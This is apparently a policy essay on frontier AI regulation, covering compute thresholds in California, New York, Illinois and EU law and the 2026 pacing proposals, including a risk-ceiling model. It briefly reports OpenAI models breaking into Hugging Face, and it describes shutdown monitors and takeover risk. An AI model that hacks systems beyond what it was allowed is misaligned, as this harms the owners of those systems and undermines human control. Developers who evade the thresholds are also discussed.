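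OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's precautions into research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details for research. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The company also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. An auditor with access could time the cutoff, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a model is honest enough to release.

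### A 2021 model of voluntary promises

Economists and computer scientists had studied such promises before any frontier developer published a framework. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modeled a race in which each developer can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

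In a simplified example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, or 150 to a company that reaches it sooner by cutting corners. Cutting corners also brings a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

- If both work safely, they share the prize and get 50 each.
- If one cuts corners, it wins the race and expects 75 (0.5 × 150), and the other gets nothing.
- If both cut corners, each expects 37.5 (0.5 × 75).

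Each company does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, although both prefer the first outcome to the last. A promise to work safely doesn't change these numbers if there is no penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is more than 25, a company will keep its promise as long as it expects its rival to do the same. If the penalty is more than 37.5, it will keep its promise even if the rival cheats.

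Han and colleagues compared such promises with a policy of punishing everyone who takes risks. Punishing everyone can do harm when the risk is small. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, two companies that cut corners would each expect a payoff of 60 (0.8 × 75), more than they would get by working safely. Voluntary promises avoid this harm because companies can decline to make them where speed is worth the risk. In the model, promises led to good outcomes whether or not speed was worth the risk, if rivals or an institution punished the companies that broke them.

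The argument depends mostly on that proviso, which requires somebody to notice the breach and be able to punish it. The simplified version also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. If it would also harm the public, companies left to choose will make too few promises.

### What punishes a breach

No one had the job of deciding whether a company had kept its Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information for the model until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. The company replied that it was meeting them.

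OpenAI had a similar dispute over its own framework in February 2026. It had treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk, but the safeguard itself, in the next column, has no such condition, so the watchdog's reading fits the text better. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement over the word "and" in the federal safety valve, whereas OpenAI interprets its own framework.

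Independent graders provide some of the scrutiny that a court would. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it had not disclosed good security. Either way, a zero did a company little harm beyond some damage to its reputation.

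Reputation matters more when customers and investors respond to it, but their response may be, in the terms of the 2021 model, a penalty for keeping a promise. Some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave because it withheld a model, and Jackson notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Governments have started to impose binding rules on AI developers. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the European Union gained powers in August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore drop those extra practices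 with less legal risk than the ones it has written down for regulators.

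## Fixed thresholds in enacted AI laws

The laws for which OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to developers whose training compute passes a set amount. That amount is a coverage threshold, which determines who must comply, like the income above which a person has to file a tax return. Most AI laws enacted so far contain only coverage thresholds, not numerical limits on what developers may do, as a speed limit is for drivers. A developer that crosses a threshold has to publish, assess or report something, but still decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release.

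### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 introduced the threshold that American laws still use, 10²⁶ training operations. A company that trained a model with more than that had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of the model's safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as high. The order set no safety standard at either threshold, and it let the Commerce Department revise both without asking Congress. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

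California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to test these models, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and undergo annual outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. This limit was a standard rather than a fixed number, but a developer could not have escaped it by rewriting its own policy.

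Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in particular that its trigger covered large, expensive models even if people used them only for harmless tasks, but missed smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. Any proxy is over- and underinclusive in this way. LexBlog quotes Newsom's call for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." A year later, he signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold but without the limit on release.

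### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

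Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report before or when releasing a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own precautions while giving the state ways to check their claims. Moses notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

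SB 53 was stricter in draft. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covers.

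SB 53's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident rather than its compute threshold. Under that definition, for example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer may therefore have no duty to report alarming behavior by a model well above the coverage threshold.

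According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Newsom then ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

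New York's RAISE Act lost its limit in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amendment removed the ban before it had applied to anyone. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it also replaced much of the Act with text from California's law.

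The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the original condition that a model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the act now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, as California does, and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York remains stricter than California on reporting, since developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that, unlike most similar laws, the act has no protections for whistleblowers.

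Illinois also followed California's approach in SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective from the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. California had removed a similar one from its own bill the year before.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, treats all three state laws as transparency laws. It presents mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against fixing technical safeguards in a statute, but a weaker one against a broad standard such as "no unreasonable risk," which courts could apply to methods invented after the law passed.

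### The EU's lower line

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to persuade it that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

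The duties that follow go further than those in the American states. A developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to reduce risk is substantive, but the Act doesn't define how much risk may remain. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, however much compute the system took to train.

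These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal did not delay the duties of frontier developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Coverage threshold | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | None |
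| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | None; removed by amendment |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None; annual audits from 2028 |
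| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations | Duty to reduce systemic risk; regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Following a framework and amending it

State laws of this kind make a company's own policy more like a binding rule. According to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters, a large frontier developer must "write, implement" and publish a framework for its frontier models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project therefore accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise.

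The developer may still change the framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Nobody has to approve the change, even if it weakens the framework. A company that expects to break its framework can therefore avoid a violation by amending it first. The requirements still have some value, because the company must follow the current version until it amends it and must make the change public.

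In February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but California could enforce only the separate compliance framework that the company had written for SB 53. Even if the promise had been in that framework, Anthropic could lawfully have removed it by publishing the change and its reasons, much as it did anyway.

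New York took most of its final text from California, and developers in New York have the same freedom to revise their frameworks. Illinois's annual audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework unnoticed, but an auditor will find no breach if a company has kept a weak promise. AEI's report credits these laws with holding developers to their safety commitments, which is fair as long as developers don't change those commitments.

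The EU's approach depends less on what a company writes. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also adopt a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, which a developer cannot amend. SB 1047's limit on release would have worked similarly.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large in California, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. A state penalty alone is unlikely to stop a developer from breaking its framework when following it would mean a long delay, though a public finding of a violation might worry customers and investors.

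### Claude models below the line

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations matched the frontier poorly. In early December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. He attributed this mainly to better algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same amount of computing.

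The company's figure seems to count compute much as California does. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. Omitted training therefore does not explain why the models fell below the threshold.

A leading model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would not count as a frontier model in California, so its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it or cover it in the developer's framework. The 2023 executive order would not have required a report on its training either. New York's definition also excludes it, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The EU's presumption would apply, because the model's training compute is eight times the European threshold.

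California's law can still apply to the company through its other models. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and some duties, including protecting whistleblowers, apply to the company as a whole. Anthropic is probably in this position. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Kaplan's statement was consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations and some of its Opus models having used fewer. These are guesses, since Anthropic did not say which models exceeded the threshold.

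In California, a company with billions in revenue is not a large frontier developer unless it also meets the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the computation used to train its models. If a company with $40 billion in revenue trained every model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would impose no duties on it. A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors but had no sales could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and not have to write a framework. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to which companies can afford to build a dangerous model, though the revenue threshold does spare companies that can't afford the paperwork.

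Anthropic publishes safety information about its models whether or not a law requires it, so the gap may not yet have kept much from the public. But publication is again voluntary for models the law does not cover.

### Training compute and drug weight as proxies

Drug weight and training compute are easier to measure than a dealer's role or a model's danger. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A law that applied only after a capability test would often come too late to govern the training.

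The two proxies mostly fail in opposite directions. Drug weight caught couriers as well as major dealers, while the American compute threshold now misses models as capable as some that it covers. The compute threshold does not need to be very accurate, because an error under SB 53 may mean an unnecessary or missing document, whereas an error under the drug laws could send someone to prison for ten years. It would need to be much more accurate if a legislature used it to ban or delay models, as some of the 2026 proposals might.

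Compute also becomes a worse proxy over time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed for a given ability. Drug weight was always a weak sign of a person's role, but there is no strong reason for it to get weaker every year. Nesov guessed that new methods in 2026 had cut the compute needed to about a third. If that happened every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 10²⁶ in the second and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the third. The second model would fall outside California's law, which applies only to models trained with *more* than 10²⁶ operations. Models with the same ability would stay above the EU's threshold until the fifth year, when they would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

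People who control the measurement may also adjust it. Federal prosecutors wanted the ten-year minimum to apply in some crack cases, and recorded weights clustered just above 280 grams. The models of a developer that wanted to avoid SB 53 would instead cluster just below 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement, quoted by backslashN, that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ is not much evidence of this. Extra compute is useful, so a company trying only to avoid the law would have stopped close to the threshold. The fines and paperwork are also too small to justify redesigning a leading model, though a ban could change that.

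Outsiders would have trouble detecting such avoidance. A court can order a second laboratory to weigh a bag of drugs, but outsiders rely on estimates of training compute, and Kaplan noted that public estimates for Claude had usually been too high. Outsiders therefore placed some Claude models closer to the threshold than they were, or above it when they were below.

### Who can change the numbers

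In October 2025, the law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* that the threshold could cover too many companies as computing gets cheaper and investment continues. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that it could also miss capable models. Both can happen together if more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations while the best developers need fewer. The threshold could then cover a less capable model from a less efficient company and miss a more capable one.

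The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 wanted thresholds that officials could update easily "to avoid ossification," as quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. The Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047 would have gone further by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's digest.

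Under SB 53, correcting a threshold is likely to be slow. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the following January, and that faster action generally needs a two-thirds vote or an emergency measure. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and legislators adopt it that year, it will probably apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a threshold that was right in January 2027 will be three times too high by January 2028. The department also stopped taking public comments for its first review on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

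The statute directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These are good qualities in a rule, but the first two favor compute thresholds over direct tests of capability. The need for outside verification is a reason to require developers to disclose their compute figures, whichever threshold the legislature chooses.

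Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for shared limits. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The loss did not reflect the improvement, which came from later training. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, a familiar kind of circumvention.

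A threshold set in dollars can cover fewer models over time, because the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. SB 1047 would also have raised its cost thresholds each year with inflation, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. If the price of computing halved, a model that once cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill, even as the threshold rose.

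New York gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, so some of its rules can change without a new statute (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The EU gives officials the most discretion. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and can designate a single model in the meantime. This flexibility makes it easier to keep the law focused on the most capable models, but a future Commission could also raise the threshold until it covers very few of them. The drug weights in federal law are harder to change in either direction. Congress took 24 years to correct the weight of crack that triggers a mandatory minimum, although critics had attacked it for much of that time.

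### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could also undo state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some of the states that had them.

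A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and a conflict is hard to show while Congress has passed no comparable rules for frontier developers. Moses reports that California's laws are among the task force's targets and expects any binding safety requirement there to face the same opposition.

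The state laws also allow for federal standards. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any federal ones, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. In New York, according to Davis Polk, the new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. Developers could then follow one set of rules instead of several. But Congress could also override several state laws at once with a weaker standard, including any stricter limits the states had added by then.

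## Proposals of 2026 to limit AI risk in advance

The state laws in force let frontier developers decide how fast to build and how much risk to take. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By December, company leaders, researchers and members of Congress had proposed ways to do this. Some proposals would set a waiting time, others would set how companies divide their computing power, and others would cap the risk. The bills in Congress mostly specify who would make these decisions.

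### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The November essay outlined legislation that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

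The most specific proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may help improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long this would delay AI progress. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none "significantly" greater than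 the last.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues.

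### Limits on compute, research models and risk

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Option | Example | What the regulator must observe |
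|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model the researchers use |
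| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

Lifland and colleagues would introduce these measures roughly in order, starting with the simplest, but would use either the compute shares or the lag, not both. The shares in the example leave at most 5 percent of a company's compute for making models more capable. A company could try to pass off capabilities work as safety research, so it would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. Rivals could then copy any advance it made there.

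In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler version, in which auditors verify how each company uses its compute and the government caps the share that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They thought this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and proposed using the year to set up a more durable policy.

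Only the risk cap limits risk directly, while the other options limit proxies for it. It would reward a company for choosing safer methods and let it move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But if three companies each ran the full 1 percent risk allowed every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent (1 − 0.99³⁶).

A risk cap also depends on assessments that nobody yet knows how to make. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes the related idea of letting a company deploy a model once auditors accept its argument that the model is safe. Westover says we don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover also compares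 the approach to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. Lifland and colleagues still think a well-run risk cap is the best long-term option, though they concede that it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills

Three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

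| Bill | Rule on release | Who tests models | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model first | Independent organizations | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in what companies put into development |

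Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July 2026 version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill, like the other two, lets states keep stronger laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

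The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. Its regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The sponsors describe the bill as a floor for state laws and as built to adapt to new technology (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let officials limit the pace of development but would not set a limit itself. A later administration could set a loose limit or none, much as successive attorneys general changed charging policy while the drug minimums stayed in force.

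The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI could go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in the same length of time.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Targeted News Service reports that the MONITOR Act was introduced on December 3. The present Congress ends a month later, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. The administration is acting without a new statute. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

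### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The worry is that strict rules would protect Anthropic from competition, because a large company can afford evaluators, audits and delays that would ruin a smaller one.

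Amodei had answered a similar complaint from Sacks in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the amount of computing that powerful models need.

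This is a good answer for startups, but it is less convincing for a company that has only just reached the frontier, because outside testing may take up a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. The waiting period could have the opposite effect, falling mainly on whichever company is ahead, if "significantly greater" means greater than any model already in use.

Other critics think Anthropic has asked for too little regulation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft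 was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Hashim thought it read as though business interests had won.

The November plan partly answers this criticism. It replaces the numerical trigger with a broader standard, unacceptable risk. The number would also have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to predict the damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to use federal law to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But the plan is only an essay, and the bill text Anthropic supports will be a better test of its intentions.

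### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Most of these proposals assume that extra time will make AI safer. How much safer depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured this. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without that measurement.

The model covers the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A single company divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator makes two promises in advance:

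- A ceiling: the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI will never exceed a set level.
- A deadline: no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent the lead that the country can afford to lose to a rival.

At any moment, the risk is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. h(F) is the danger of operating a model of that capability, and k(F) is the danger of each further step. Safety research adds to S, the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the risk. Slower development spreads the steps over more time but leaves their total danger unchanged, and it adds months of operating dangerous models. In this risk model, delay therefore helps only if the company learns enough about safety in the meantime.

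Gan then works out the least time in which any policy could keep the ceiling:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a risk rate of 2.82 a month. If that lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 94 percent.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research must reduce the risk by a factor of about 57. That takes an S of at least 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57.
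3. With all compute going to safety research at the productivity Gan assumes, S grows by at most 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months (4.05 ÷ 0.236).
4. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can keep both promises.

Reaching 0.57 does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the models. Gan therefore tests a policy that includes both safety research and model building. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It uses the rest for safety research and finishes in month 30.

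This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether another policy could. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure uses the full assumed level of productivity, so the gap would be wider if both figures used 0.69. But customers would get no service for two and a half years, a loss Gan values at 13 percent of what they would have received over five years.

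The low risk comes more from Gan's policy than from the ceiling. The policy stays well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. A company that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would run a total risk of about 77 percent (1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30)), slightly higher than at full speed. A monthly ceiling therefore gives little protection unless the regulator also limits how long a company may stay close to it.

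### Which inputs are judgments

Nearly all the numbers behind these results are judgments. Gan takes five from the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 12 months of tolerable delay, the number of frontier companies (three), and an estimate that strict risk assessment would reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan derives the assumed productivity of safety research from that last estimate, by treating strict assessment as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculating how productive the research would have to be for such a pause to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40. By this calculation, a month of research at the company's usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later risk.

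Gan also chose how compute is divided at full speed, the even split between the danger of operating models and the danger of improving them, and the ceiling. Gan set the ceiling at the level where a company that slowed down only when necessary would use up exactly the 12 months of delay. Gan says the numbers show what the Project's judgments imply and are not estimates.

Many experts think the danger is much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure leaves the 0.57 and the 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk and the ceiling and the productivity of research stayed the same, the minimum safety effort would fall from 17.2 months to about six. The argument that a ceiling needs a minimum amount of safety knowledge holds whatever the numbers are, but the 17.2-month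 figure depends on them.

The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that compute keeps growing whatever the rule says, and that knowledge gained from early AI models still protects against later ones. The last assumption affects when to pause. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause that moves capability compute into safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15, though it still breaks the monthly ceiling later. If research on stronger AI models is up to three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is after about nine months. But with safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the basic scenario increases the risk, because the AI model already in use is so dangerous. This supports Westover's warning about braking late.

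### Fixing compute or fixing risk

The model also shows why a regulator cannot set both the risk and the dates of development in advance. If a rule sets the shares of compute, the speed of development depends only on how much compute goes to capability research. The dates are then the same however well safety research works, but the risk varies. If a rule sets the risk, the company has to keep working on safety until the risk is low enough, so the dates depend on how well safety research works.

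Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is eight times as dangerous as the limit for release. Safety research halves the danger every two months if it is productive and every four months if it is not.

| | Productive research | Unproductive research |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixes six months of safety work | Danger falls to the acceptable level | Danger is still 2.8 times too high |
| Rule fixes the acceptable level | Release after 6 months | Release after 12 months |

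A country worried mainly about a rival may prefer to fix shares of compute, because it then knows how much of its lead it will lose, while one worried mainly about catastrophe should prefer to fix the level of risk, if anyone can measure it. Auditors can currently check shares of compute much more reliably than risk, which is a strong practical argument for starting with compute.

### Adaptive limits and rules built into chips

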